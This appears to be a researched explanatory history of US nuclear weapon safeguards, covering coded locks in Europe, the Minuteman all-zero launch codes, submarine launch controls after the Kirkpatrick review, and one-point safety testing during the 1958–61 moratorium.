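The more lasting argument was about how to handle the weapons in a crisis. In peacetime, weapons that are not on alert sit in a few storage sites, which are easy to guard but also easy for an enemy to find. When war threatens, a commander wants to spread them among many units so that one attack cannot destroy or capture them all. Without locks, this gives scattered units usable nuclear weapons before the President has decided whether to use any, and a cautious President might refuse until it was too late to move them. With locks, he can let the weapons leave storage early and send the codes only if he decides to authorize their use.

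The Joint Chiefs were right that adding a part to a bomb does not make the bomb itself more ready for use, but they had not considered that a President might let them do more with a locked bomb. Locked weapons could be both better controlled and better protected against a surprise attack than unlocked ones in a storage bunker.

This argument had limits too. A dispersed unit depends entirely on its communications to use a locked weapon, so an officer who expected to lose contact with headquarters would still prefer an unlocked one. Small units in the field also have fewer guards than a storage site, so dispersal offset some of the security that the lock added. The argument was strongest for later weapons that disabled themselves when tampered with.

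### A program that kept running late

By September 1962, the Joint Chiefs had only submitted a schedule for installing the locks, on August 11, and McNamara was still considering it. Popular accounts make the installation sound quicker. Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog, says Kennedy's order was "carried out and completed by September 1962." The Joint Staff's briefing to Bundy referred to the "possible" installation of the locks, an odd word to use three months after the President had committed the government to buying them. The wording may reflect reluctance, or just ordinary staff caution, since Kennedy had kept the right to approve the schedule.

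The Joint Staff was more positive about Sandia, which it thought was making rapid progress on locks that met more of the military's requirements. Two Sandia technicians had joined a military group surveying NATO's weapons, and within six weeks the laboratory had developed and demonstrated a new device. Stevens writes that the commission's factories were similarly fast, and that conversion kits reached the Air Force units with custody of the missiles within months of the money becoming available.

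Some locks were reportedly in place by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none, although they were first on every list to receive them. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission. Locks would have given him a way to prevent an unauthorized launch without destroying the missiles.

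Wiesner had expected the last American weapons in Europe to have locks by August 1964. That July, the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) gave a modified schedule of the locks required for 1964, 1965 and 1966. Either the work was late or the program had grown to include new weapons, but several deletions in the declassified schedules make it hard to tell which.

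Ten years later the program was still unfinished. In 1974 Greece's military rulers intervened in Cyprus, and Turkey, a fellow NATO member, invaded the island. According to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Department of Defense history, Greece pulled its forces out of NATO's military structure because it was angry that the United States had not pushed Turkey to withdraw. Congress then suspended military aid to Turkey, and Turkey closed American intelligence facilities in response.

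During the fighting the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, learned that many of the battlefield nuclear weapons in the region had no coded locks, and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. Thomas Reed, a later Secretary of the Air Force, gave this account in a memoir published thirty years afterward. He did not name the two countries, but no other pair of NATO allies fought each other that year. The situation closely resembled what Holifield had feared in 1960, except that the allies were threatening each other.

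Reed's account is hard to reconcile with a schedule that ran to 1966. Newer weapons may have reached Europe without locks, or the Pentagon may have let the program slip once the public argument was over. Not everyone involved seems to have been equally alarmed. Worry about the weapons in Turkey resurfaced in mid-1975, as the Turks closed American bases. The National Security Archive quotes General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, telling President Ford that the Turks had been behaving "responsibly." The Archive also quotes an older allegation, which Norstad denied, that he had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of Turkey because the country was so unstable.

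The Pentagon finished putting locks on its weapons in Europe about two years after the Cyprus crisis, some twelve years later than Wiesner had planned. Even then, many were mechanical combination locks, the simplest kind, which Wiesner had meant only as a stopgap. According to Stein and Feaver, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had them in 1981. These locks satisfied Kennedy's order, since every weapon had a lock, but they gave much less protection against a thief than the newer types did.

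### The eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not apply to Minuteman, the long-range missile that the Air Force began to deploy in silos in the United States during the Cuban crisis. The Pentagon considered a lock for it, but officials put off the decision until they had considered a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 10, 1963).

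In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) writes that McNamara told him in January 2004 that, as Secretary of Defense, he had personally made sure the locks went onto the missiles. Blair replied that the locks were there but that everyone knew the combination. He said Strategic Air Command had set them to eight zeros because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged."

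The National Park Service records that Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and worked underground as a launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. His column attracted wide attention about ten years after it was published, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) cites *Foreign Policy*, which had seen the correspondence. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM," meaning a Minuteman missile.

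Before turning their keys to launch a missile, the crew had to "enable" it, which prepared it to recognize a launch command. Blair (2015) answered the denial by citing the Air Force's own unclassified manuals. According to the manual in force in June 1973, a panel in the launch center had eight small wheels for entering a code, and crews were to keep them at 00000000 "under normal conditions." To enable the missiles in a war, a crew member turned a switch on the panel 45 degrees. The checklist had no step for entering a code. Blair adds that he and thousands of other crew members could confirm that the wheels also stayed at zero during the launch procedure.

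In the manual of March 1978, the wheels no longer rest at zero, and the checklist has a new step in which a crew member inserts an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair quotes the reason from Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977. The command wanted fewer missile crews, so each crew would be on duty more often, and it planned to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. To make this safe, it had to end the launch center's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code." From then on, the code came with the order to launch.

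This is strong evidence for the central point, because the command's historian had no reason to help Blair. Before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without a code from outside. The remaining safeguard was that two officers had to act together, and Blair says that crews were sleeping on duty, against the rules.

The denial may still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code for enable command" available to a second panel, which sent the command to the missiles. The zeros may have been only the setting that let the equipment send a different, secret code stored inside it. If so, nobody ever enabled a missile with the code 00000000, but the crew could still enable one by leaving the wheels at zero and turning a switch. According to Blair, the Air Force also told Congress that crews had needed to receive a code during the 1970s, and showed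 a picture of the new panel as an illustration. That was accurate for the last years of the decade but misleading about the earlier ones.

Blair's evidence is weaker on dates and motives. His manuals cover the 1970s, but some news reports dated the use of the zeros from 1962, before the Pentagon had decided whether Minuteman should have a lock. The manuals show how the crews set the wheels but not why. The claim that Strategic Air Command meant to get around a safeguard therefore depends on Blair's own account, though it is plausible given how the command felt about locks. Blair also changed his emphasis on why the practice ended. His 2004 column went directly from his own campaign, including a 1977 article on nuclear terrorism written with Garry Brewer, to the activation of the locks that year. By 2015 he gave the savings on crews as the reason.

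Kennedy's order had left out Minuteman, so the missiles' all-zero codes did not defy it, though the story is often told that way. Officers in Europe had come to value locks on battlefield weapons because the locks let them move the weapons early in a crisis. Strategic Air Command similarly accepted an outside code when it wanted to run its missiles with fewer people. Its bombers received coded controls at about the same time. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command now provide the codes that Minuteman crews need.

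## Why did missile submarines go without coded locks?

From 1977, Strategic Air Command's missile crews needed a code from outside to launch, but the crews of the Navy's missile submarines did not need one until October 1997. Before then, a submarine on patrol carried everything its crew needed to launch. The rules required the crew to wait for an order, but the equipment did not prevent them from launching without one.

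The Navy's long-range submarine missiles had no permissive action links, although some of its far less powerful nuclear weapons did. The Los Angeles Times was therefore a little too broad when it reported in February 1990 that the Navy was the only service without the locks on its nuclear weapons. Kennedy's 1962 order had covered bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, and a surety report from the late 1980s, which The Black Vault has published, included plans to upgrade older bombs for Navy and Marine aircraft, with Category D locks where appropriate. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who compiled the public record on the locks at Columbia University, notes that some other naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had locks that were used only ashore.

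### The Navy's reasons

The White House had ordered the first locks largely because of allied pilots and exposed bases. Missile submarines had American crews, and a thief would have had to find the boat at sea and board it to steal a warhead. The exemption began with the approval of Holifield, who had pressed hard for locks in Europe but told Lemnitzer in 1962 that his committee saw no need for them aboard American ships.

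The Navy also worried about communications. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so a submerged crew is hard to reach. Missile submarines are meant to survive an attack and strike back afterwards, when the headquarters and transmitters ashore might be gone. A U.S. Naval Institute (1988) article on the submarine force argued that a President who wanted to choose targets flexibly would need command posts and communication links that lasted as long as the weapons. It quoted Donald Latham, the Pentagon official responsible for these systems, who wanted them to last at least six months. If the missiles needed a code and the links failed before it arrived, the crew could not launch them.

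Navy writers gave a different account of communications when they were defending the submarines against other critics. According to one article in the Naval Submarine League's archive, an agency independent of the Navy evaluated communications on every patrol and found that contact with submarines on alert had been "virtually unbroken" for two decades. Another League article cited John Weinstein, an official who worked on the nuclear command system, as writing in 1989 that many of the ways of sending a launch order could withstand the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

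The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a perfect record in peacetime is little evidence of what would happen the day after a nuclear attack. But Wiesner's answer to Kennedy also applied at sea, because a captain who could not receive a code would not receive an order to launch either.

### Many hands

The Navy's main argument was about how many people a launch required. Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain who managed weapons surety work at the Applied Physics Laboratory, outlined the launch procedure for the Naval Submarine League in the late 1990s.

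The order to launch is a short coded message that has to serve submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, because a President under attack might have time to approve only one message. It identifies the forces, the targets and the time of the strike, and contains an authentication value that must match a sealed one controlled jointly by two people on the submarine. Before 1997, if everything matched and the message made sense in the circumstances, the captain announced over the ship's loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed. The executive officer, his second in command, made a similar announcement on a separate telephone circuit, and the missile crew could proceed only after hearing both. The Navy used different words for drills and test launches, so a captain could not pass off a real launch as an exercise.

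Launching also took several keys and, by Bellovin's account, the participation of most of the crew. The Navy maintained that so many people could not start a war by mistake or by conspiracy, so a lock would be redundant. Requiring most of the crew was a much stronger safeguard than the one in a Minuteman launch center, where two officers sat alone underground. It was still weaker than the number of people involved suggests, because most of them would not have seen the message and would have acted on what the captain and executive officer told them. The real check was the smaller group who handled the message and the authenticator.

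Admiral Holland, who had directed nuclear warfare planning on the Navy's staff, compared the Navy with the Air Force in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, a letter about Lyman's article. He recalled that the Air Force had cut its missile launch crews from four men in the older Titan centers to two for Minuteman, and had added locks to compensate. He dated the locks more than a decade too early, but he was right that the Air Force had used them to make up for smaller crews. The Navy had plenty of people, so it saw no reason to do the same.

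### The critics

According to Holland, criticism of the submarines began only in the late 1970s, first from advocates of land-based missiles, who had a budgetary interest in finding fault with them, and later from academics. He said the most eloquent of the academics had served in the Air Force. He named no one, but the description fits Blair. Holland thought that those who kept asking for more locks really wanted nuclear disarmament.

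Whatever the critics' motives, a crew that can launch without a code from outside can launch without an order, however unlikely it is to do so. Training, selection and procedure reduce the chance, but they rely on the same people the safeguard is supposed to restrain. In July 1989 a fire-control technician from the submarine *Alaska*, who had passed the Navy's reliability screening and whose job was to help launch its missiles, murdered an elderly couple in their home. The Navy noted that he could not have launched anything alone, but critics noted that the screening had missed him.

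The spread of nuclear cruise missiles added another argument for coded locks. By 1990 the Navy was putting the missiles on many of its smaller ships, and the Los Angeles Times reported that some independent experts feared that more sailors would have access to the weapons and that one of them might launch without the President's approval. Any protection that came from the complexity of a submarine launch did not automatically extend to a destroyer.

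Harvard's Kennedy School of Government held a conference on the subject in February 1986. Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game at Strategic Air Command to test whether the Navy's missile submarines could survive, read the draft minutes. He warned in the Naval Submarine League's journal of a serious campaign to put locks on every Navy missile and give civilians control of the codes. Miller considered people who worried about a war started "by mistake or contrivance" to be among the more sensible opponents of the Trident submarine. But he thought they failed to understand "special trust and confidence," the phrase in an American officer's commission, and were inventing stories about captains who blew up the world.

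He also feared that locks would make Trident less reliable and so weaken its value as a deterrent. Around 1987, a quarter of a century after Kennedy's order, he acknowledged that this effect had not been analyzed. He wrote that it "could stand some good analysis" and suggested that some junior officers build a model of it. The Navy may have had classified estimates, but its public defenders were citing a loss of reliability that they had not measured.

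### The Kirkpatrick review

Neither side had won the argument over locks on submarines when the end of the Cold War settled it. Senator Sam Nunn and President George H. W. Bush separately pressed for a review of safeguards against accidental and unauthorized launch, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a committee on "fail-safe and risk reduction." Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it, and R. L. J. Long, a retired admiral, was her deputy. The committee had started work by November 1991 and reported in 1992.

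Large parts of the committee's report remain classified. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that Nunn later co-founded, describes what the government has released. Cheney asked the committee to judge both sides of the always/never problem, meaning how well the command system guarded against unauthorized use and how well it ensured prompt use when the President ordered it. He also asked whether coded devices on sea-based weapons were desirable and feasible. To test its conclusions, the committee heard from experts outside the government, had some participants argue the opposing case and recorded dissenting views.

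One working group considered electronic locks with cryptographic codes for all nuclear weapons at sea. Another studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch, when a lock would no longer help. There is little public information about what the committee recommended or whether anything came of it.

For missile submarines the committee recommended a more modest measure than the first idea. Lyman writes that it wanted the Navy to put one critical component of the launch system in a safe on board. The crew would not have the combination until it arrived from outside with the launch order. Cheney accepted this and ordered the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994) announced that all American nuclear weapons systems, including submarines, would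 have coded control devices by 1997.

Lyman gives two reasons for the Navy's change of position. First, the Soviet threat was receding, so the submarine force could accept a little less readiness in exchange for a lower risk of nuclear war. Second, a combination sent from outside the submarine would give the captain a second proof that his order was genuine. Different organizations create the authentication value and the combination and distribute them by separate routes. The two come together only at the highest command posts, so forging an order would mean compromising both.

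He insists that stopping a rogue crew was not a reason, and that the committee had examined that danger and found it as "fallacious" as ever. The released parts of the report are not enough to check this claim. It fits poorly with a mandate that covered unauthorized use, and a combination kept off the submarine does prevent the crew from launching on their own, whether or not that was the stated purpose. His explanation also let the Navy avoid conceding an argument it had been making for years.

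### A key in a safe

The Navy chose the captain's key, one of those required for a launch, as the component. It moved the key from the safe that held the sealed authenticators to a new safe with two combination locks, both set to the same number so that the safe would still open if one jammed. A team from shore sets the combination, working in two groups that each know only half of it. When a genuine order arrives, the crew works out the combination from a value in the message, using a method the National Security Agency helped develop.

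The Navy had decided that the system must not delay a launch, lengthen the order or reduce the missiles' reliability. Crews also had to be able to test and maintain the launch equipment, fire test missiles while carrying armed ones, and jettison a missile in an emergency. According to Lyman, the system met all these conditions. Opening the safe adds no time because the crew works out the combination during the rest of the procedure.

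The Navy installed it on every missile submarine in the summer of 1997 and put it into force on October 1, according to Lyman. NTI, working from secondary sources, says only that the work finished in 1996 or 1997. Lyman's date is more precise and closer to the source. *Crimson Tide*, a 1995 film about a mutiny over an unclear launch order, ended with a statement that new codes were coming in 1997, which was nearly right. Lyman wrote his article to complain about the rest of the film.

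The system resembles the arming plug of the 1950s more than a permissive action link, but it keeps the vital part from an American crew rather than from allied troops. The Navy had no requirement to lock individual missiles or warheads, so guards and locked buildings must protect those kept ashore.

### British submarines

Britain buys the same missiles, so the American designers could not change equipment that the two navies shared. Keeping a key in a safe easily met that condition and let Britain go on operating Trident without any code, American or otherwise.

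In March 1995 Lord Kennet asked the British government whether its Trident missiles would have coded control devices like the American ones, and whether Britain alone would control them. According to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, the government replied that it did not comment in detail on such arrangements but that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent."

WSWS (2007), a socialist news site hostile to British nuclear policy, summarized a 2007 report by the BBC program *Newsnight*. According to that summary, until the Royal Air Force gave up its last nuclear bomb in 1998, crews armed the bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock, and the bombs themselves had no other security. The program also reported that submarine crews could still launch without any government control, by deliberate policy. The BBC reportedly concluded that Britain was the only nuclear power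 without a fail-safe, but outsiders could not know this about countries such as Israel or Pakistan. No official account confirms the report about the submarines, though the government's silence is consistent with it.

Britain had better reasons than the United States to leave its submarine missiles unlocked. The United States could spread codes among command posts across a continent and on aircraft. A few weapons could destroy the whole British government, and if the code were lost with it, the country's only nuclear force would be unusable. However, Rear Admiral John Gower, in a paper summarized by the Institute for Security and Technology, says communications with the submarines are continuously available to the Prime Minister, through many paths and with fall-back systems. If that is also true in war, a code could reach the submarines whenever a launch order could.

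The European Leadership Network (2025) argued that Britain and France should lead on fail-safe measures because it is unclear whether Washington is still willing to work on reducing nuclear risks. It acknowledged that Russia and China might not respond to greater openness about nuclear safety and security.

### Was the exemption sound?

In 1962 there were good reasons to leave missile submarines without coded locks. The locks then available suited bombs and warheads that foreign troops handled, and submarine crews were among the people least likely to lose a weapon to a thief or an ally. Until the mid-1970s the Navy was also no further behind in adopting locks than Strategic Air Command, whose two-man crews needed a code from outside the crew more than submarine crews did.

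The Navy's next twenty years without locks are harder to defend on engineering grounds. Once bombers and land-based missiles needed codes, launch messages had to carry them, and the Navy eventually used a value in those messages without making them longer. The rest of its solution was a safe with combination locks, which had been available all along. The cryptographic method may have been difficult, and Lyman could not discuss it. Still, the Navy had argued for years that locks were unnecessary and might compromise its missiles, and when a Secretary of Defense required one, it found that it could add one with almost no loss of readiness.

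The Navy's autonomy explains that delay better. Kennedy's order had not covered the missile submarines, and no later President or Secretary of Defense overruled the Navy until the Kirkpatrick review. Before then, the people asking for locks were academics and rival missile advocates, whom the Navy could ignore. As far as outsiders know, nothing went wrong, so the Navy's confidence in its crews may have been justified. The combination still provides protection if that confidence proves misplaced, and it turned out to cost little.

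### Who can send the code

The new system took the ability to launch away from submarine crews and gave it to whoever holds the codes ashore. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that only the Pentagon's war room and alternate command centers hold the unlock and authentication codes. If the codes match, crews assume that the President gave the order. Submarines could fire about 15 minutes after the President's order, though they would surface to confirm it if there had been no earlier alert. Commanders who received the same message and thought it a terrible mistake could try to send a cancellation, but Blair thinks it would almost certainly arrive too late.

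Blair's proposals concern the President. One would require the Secretary of Defense to confirm that an order for the first use of nuclear weapons came from the President, and the Attorney General to certify that it was legal. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the President's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons to a 1948 policy paper and finds that this authority rests largely on tradition. It cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the President having sole authority. In 1962, the year he ordered the locks, Kennedy remarked that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the President's, and that history had given him the power.

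In a paper also published by the Institute for Security and Technology, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that every nuclear state at some point hands over the ability to use its weapons to the people who hold them, whatever its rules on authority, and that states differ in when they do so. Britain reportedly does it before its submarines sail, while the United States now does it when it sends the launch message.

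After that message arrives, the lock no longer prevents a launch. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American controls concentrate on the time before the President authorizes any strike, and that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows once he has ordered a first, limited one. On submarines, for example, the Navy locked up one key instead of locking each missile, so a captain ordered to fire a single missile would also have the key to fire the others, and only his orders and his crew would keep him from using it.

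## What is one-point safety, and how was it pursued without nuclear tests?

One-point safety is the requirement that a nuclear weapon produce almost no nuclear yield if a crash or fire sets off its conventional explosive. Designers relied on it because a code or a key in a safe does not prevent such an explosion. In 1959, eight months after the United States suspended nuclear testing, designers at Los Alamos found that some weapons already in service might not meet this requirement.

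### Four pounds and one in a million

One-point safety gets its name from accidents, in which an impact or a fire is likely to set off the explosive at one spot, which could be anywhere. For years it was a design goal without an agreed number. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set one in a memorandum that Kidder (1991) reproduces in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. His standard was that if the explosive goes off at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Four pounds is about a seven-millionth of the Hiroshima explosion.

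The probability applies to each detonation of the explosive, not to each year or each weapon. The standard assumes that a crash has already set off the explosive, and it covers only how the nuclear material responds. It doesn't cover how often crashes happen or how often they set off the explosive. Walske set another standard that spring for electrical faults that might fire the weapon in the normal way.

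Walske also required the safety to be "inherent in the nuclear design." Designers could not meet the standard by adding a mechanical safing device, a part that physically prevents a nuclear explosion until the weapon is armed, presumably because a device protects a weapon only while it is in place and working. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, wanted the government to reconsider this requirement. Mechanical safing also protects against an explosion that starts in several places at once, which one-point safety does not cover, so a warhead that failed Walske's test but had a good safing device might be safer than one that passed without a device.

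The physicists who reviewed weapon safety for Congress in 1990 under Sidney Drell wrote that there was "nothing magic" about the figures of one in a million or four pounds. They thought it mattered more to be confident that a weapon met the standard.

### Why trials cannot prove it

Trials alone cannot provide that confidence. Suppose engineers set off the explosive in *n* identical weapons and none produces a nuclear yield. If each weapon has a probability *p* of producing one, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The engineers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5 percent likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the largest value they cannot rule out is about 3/*n*. Reducing that to one in a million would take three million trials without a nuclear yield.

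A thousand trials without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of three in a thousand, which is 3,000 times too high, and ten could not rule out a rate of about 26 percent. Miller, Brown and Alonso, who worked at Livermore, wrote in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987) that a weapon in the 1980s usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests in total, and that these had to cover performance as well as safety. They called a "statistically meaningful number" of tests impossible.

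Designers could still draw useful conclusions because a safety test measures the yield, not just whether the weapon passed. A result far below four pounds is therefore stronger evidence of safety than one just under it. If designers can also calculate where an accidental explosion would do the most harm, they can test that case and argue that every other case must be milder. A few experiments can then support a claim that would otherwise require millions.

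The argument depends on finding the worst case. If the calculation has picked the wrong one, good results may show very little, and the one-in-a-million figure can be no more reliable than that calculation. Kidder reported that only since 1988 had computers been able to simulate such an accident reasonably faithfully in three dimensions, and he still considered the simulations too rudimentary to certify a weapon. Designers used them to choose the severest test, then relied on a nuclear test for the final answer. The Drell panel added that the new calculations had shown the older models to be inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than people had believed.

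### Doubts about weapons in service

In the 1950s, neither computers nor physical models could reliably predict how a weapon would behave in a one-point accident, so designers had to test. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) is a Los Alamos account of what happened when they could not test.

Around the time designers turned to sealed pits, they began to use "boosting," in which a small amount of fusion fuel makes a fission weapon much more efficient. Boosted weapons were smaller, lighter and more reliable, but making them safe by mechanical means was difficult and in some cases impossible, so the design itself had to be safe. More than a third of the 29 tests of boosted designs that Los Alamos carried out in its 1955, 1956 and 1957 series were safety tests, and their results sometimes made more development tests necessary.

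By the summer of 1958 Eisenhower had announced that testing would stop on October 31, which left the laboratories a few weeks. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, John McCone told him of plans for nine detonations in Nevada, plus up to seven underground one-point safety tests. Thorn and Westervelt remember this last series as almost entirely about one-point safety, and as only partly successful. Some designs seemed to pass and others did not, for reasons nobody understood. Production and deployment went ahead for the designs that seemed to pass.

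With no tests to prepare, the designers had time to study the puzzling results. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer of Los Alamos reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend critically on where the explosion started. This explained some of the failures, but it also cast doubt on the successful tests, which might not have started the explosion at the worst place. They warned that several weapons in the stockpile or about to enter it "may not be one-point safe."

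Four weapons that had become operational in 1958 were suddenly in doubt. The military halted production of some and severely limited how troops could handle them. According to Miller and colleagues, one of the four, the B28 hydrogen bomb, was in effect grounded, and Strategic Air Command had to put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension.

Los Alamos saw two responsible courses. It could redesign the weapons, which seemed to require nuclear tests that the moratorium ruled out. Or it could add mechanical safing, which it considered very undesirable and, for some important weapons, not feasible.

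### "Not a nuclear weapon test"

On August 26, 1959, Los Alamos proposed working around the problem with "hydronuclear" experiments, which combined conventional explosive with nuclear material but were designed to release almost no nuclear energy. The experiments were meant to show whether the weapons in question were one-point safe.

The moratorium was voluntary and had no treaty text, and nobody had decided whether it covered experiments this small. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, did not want to decide this himself. He told officials in Washington that his people had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the President understood its full implications, whether or not he announced it.

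Eisenhower decided in September to go ahead with the experiments, and preparations began at a remote site at Los Alamos. McCone wrote to him on December 18 that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. On December 29 Eisenhower said publicly that the country would continue weapon research during the suspension, including "laboratory-type experiments." Two days later Bradbury received word that the President had approved the experiments and that they were "not a nuclear weapon test."

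This was a defensible reading, since no government had officially defined a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt suggest that the term should mean a release of nuclear energy at least comparable, weight for weight, to that of high explosive, and the experiments fell far below that. But the United States had decided in secret what its undertaking allowed, and the undertaking mattered because other countries relied on it. Officials had an announcement ready in case they needed one, but apparently they never did. The experiments went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, described them in a memoir in 1976. Thorn and Westervelt call them "unobservable," so even if the Soviet government had accepted the argument, it would have had to take the one-pound limit on trust.

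Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of nuclear testing, defended the experiments in his review of the memoir because "there was no nuclear yield." Thorn and Westervelt point out that some of the experiments did produce a small yield. Scoville's support still suggests that people on both sides of the testing debate could accept the line.

Eisenhower also had a political reason to approve the experiments. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on both his administration and Kennedy's to end the testing moratorium. A grounded hydrogen bomb would have been a strong argument for ending it, and the experiments offered a way to address the bomb's safety problem while the moratorium continued.

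### What the experiments found

The first experiment took place on January 12, 1960, and eight more followed in the next month. By April 1 Los Alamos had answered its most urgent questions about two weapons. Until then, no experiment had released nuclear energy equivalent to more than about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. The laboratory carried out 35 experiments in all, and Livermore did fewer in Nevada. The largest release, in June 1961, was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound, well inside McCone's limit and at least ten times as large as any other at Los Alamos. The program ended when the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing on September 1, 1961, and Kennedy ordered preparations to do the same.

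For the first weapon, the results confirmed the danger. Los Alamos had a safer version of the design and, "by good fortune," had given it a full nuclear test before the moratorium. The laboratory could therefore modify the weapons already in the stockpile and be confident that they would still work. This closely matches Miller and colleagues' account of the B28's shift to a safer design that rested on an earlier test.

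Experiments on another weapon, which was about to enter production, gave "notably discouraging" results. They gave Los Alamos enough information to specify a version that would be one-point safe, but nobody knew what its yield would be in a war. The weapon had to wait until well after testing resumed, and finding a design that was safe and performed well enough then took a long series of tests. On several other weapons, the experiments identified the most serious safety problems but resolved only a few.

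Hydronuclear experiments could therefore help with the "never" half of always/never, but they were of almost no use for the "always" half because they released too little energy to show how a boosted weapon would perform when fired as intended. Thorn and Westervelt admit that luck decided which of the two weapons the laboratory could fix during the moratorium.

They believe the modification proved its value in January 1966, when a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. They estimate that an unmodified bomb would have been over a thousand times more likely to produce a significant nuclear yield.

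They give no absolute figure. If the modified bomb just met the later standard of one in a million, a chance a thousand times greater would be one in a thousand, so an unmodified bomb would still have produced no nuclear explosion 999 times out of 1,000. The modification was well worth making, since nobody would knowingly accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear explosion over a Spanish village. But the absence of a nuclear explosion at Palomares is no evidence that the modification worked, because there would almost certainly have been none without it. Kidder, writing in 1990, counted only one other accident in which a warhead's explosive had detonated, at Thule in Greenland in 1968. He correctly called the nuclear safety record perfect, but there were too few cases to tell whether the chance was one in a million or one in a hundred.

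### The Polaris warhead

Seven new weapon designs entered the stockpile during the moratorium. The best-known warhead from that period was Livermore's W47, which went to sea on Polaris submarines in 1960. Miller and colleagues list three problems with it that involved nuclear testing after deployment: its nuclear material was corroding, it was vulnerable to the effects of missile defenses, and its one-point safety needed improvement. Nuclear tests uncovered some of its problems, and it took further tests to resolve them. Because of the corrosion and the one-point problem, the Navy had reason to worry both that the warhead might not work and that it might not stay safe in an accident.

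The public saw a successful test on May 6, 1962, when the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile from the stockpile toward Christmas Island and the warhead exploded as intended about 1,000 miles away. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* says that the test "fully demonstrated" the program's achievements. The test showed that the missile, the submarine and the warhead could work together, but it was very weak evidence about the rest of the warheads. By the reasoning that requires three million trials for one-point safety, a single success rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above 95 percent.

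Of the fifteen weapon systems listed by Miller and colleagues, seven had a problem with one-point safety. Six of the seven, including the W47 warhead for Polaris, date from the late 1950s and early 1960s. The seventh was recent in 1987, and so secret that Miller and colleagues call it only "WXX." A nuclear test resolved a new concern about its one-point safety under certain conditions.

### Was safety a reason for more testing?

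Thorn and Westervelt concluded from the moratorium that a nation that depends on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" if it stops testing. Less than a year after the last test, much of the Los Alamos testing staff had already moved to other work. But Thorn and Westervelt's account also gives reason to doubt their conclusion. The laboratory's tests of the suspect weapons had given false reassurance, and designers found the flaw when they stopped testing long enough to analyze what they had. Part of the trouble was that the government had deployed weapons before it understood their safety tests.

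The argument resumed in 1990, when the directors of the weapons laboratories raised concerns in Congress about the safety of certain warheads. Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that July that the revelations "underscore the importance of testing," to find weaknesses and to correct them. Members of Congress who wanted to limit testing asked Kidder for a second opinion. He gave Representative Dante Fascell a short one, which was later published as *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, and followed it with a much longer one in July 1991.

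His main finding was that the country could bring its weapons up to modern safety standards with ten to twenty nuclear tests. By then most of the unsafe weapons were old and about to be retired. Among those the government planned to keep, only the warheads on Minuteman and Trident missiles fell short of those standards. They had modern electrical protection but lacked a type of explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. Designing three new warheads would take about twenty tests. Using existing warheads for two of the three would cut the number to ten.

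Those figures vary widely depending on what the government retired and how safe it wanted the rest to be. Kidder assumed that putting the safer explosive into a type of warhead would take about six tests, and that giving a fire-resistant core to one that already had the explosive would take three more.

| Retirement of older warheads | Tests to give every warhead the safer explosive | Tests to add a fire-resistant core as well |
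|---|---|---|
| On the existing schedule | 80 | 100 |
| Faster | 20 | 40 |

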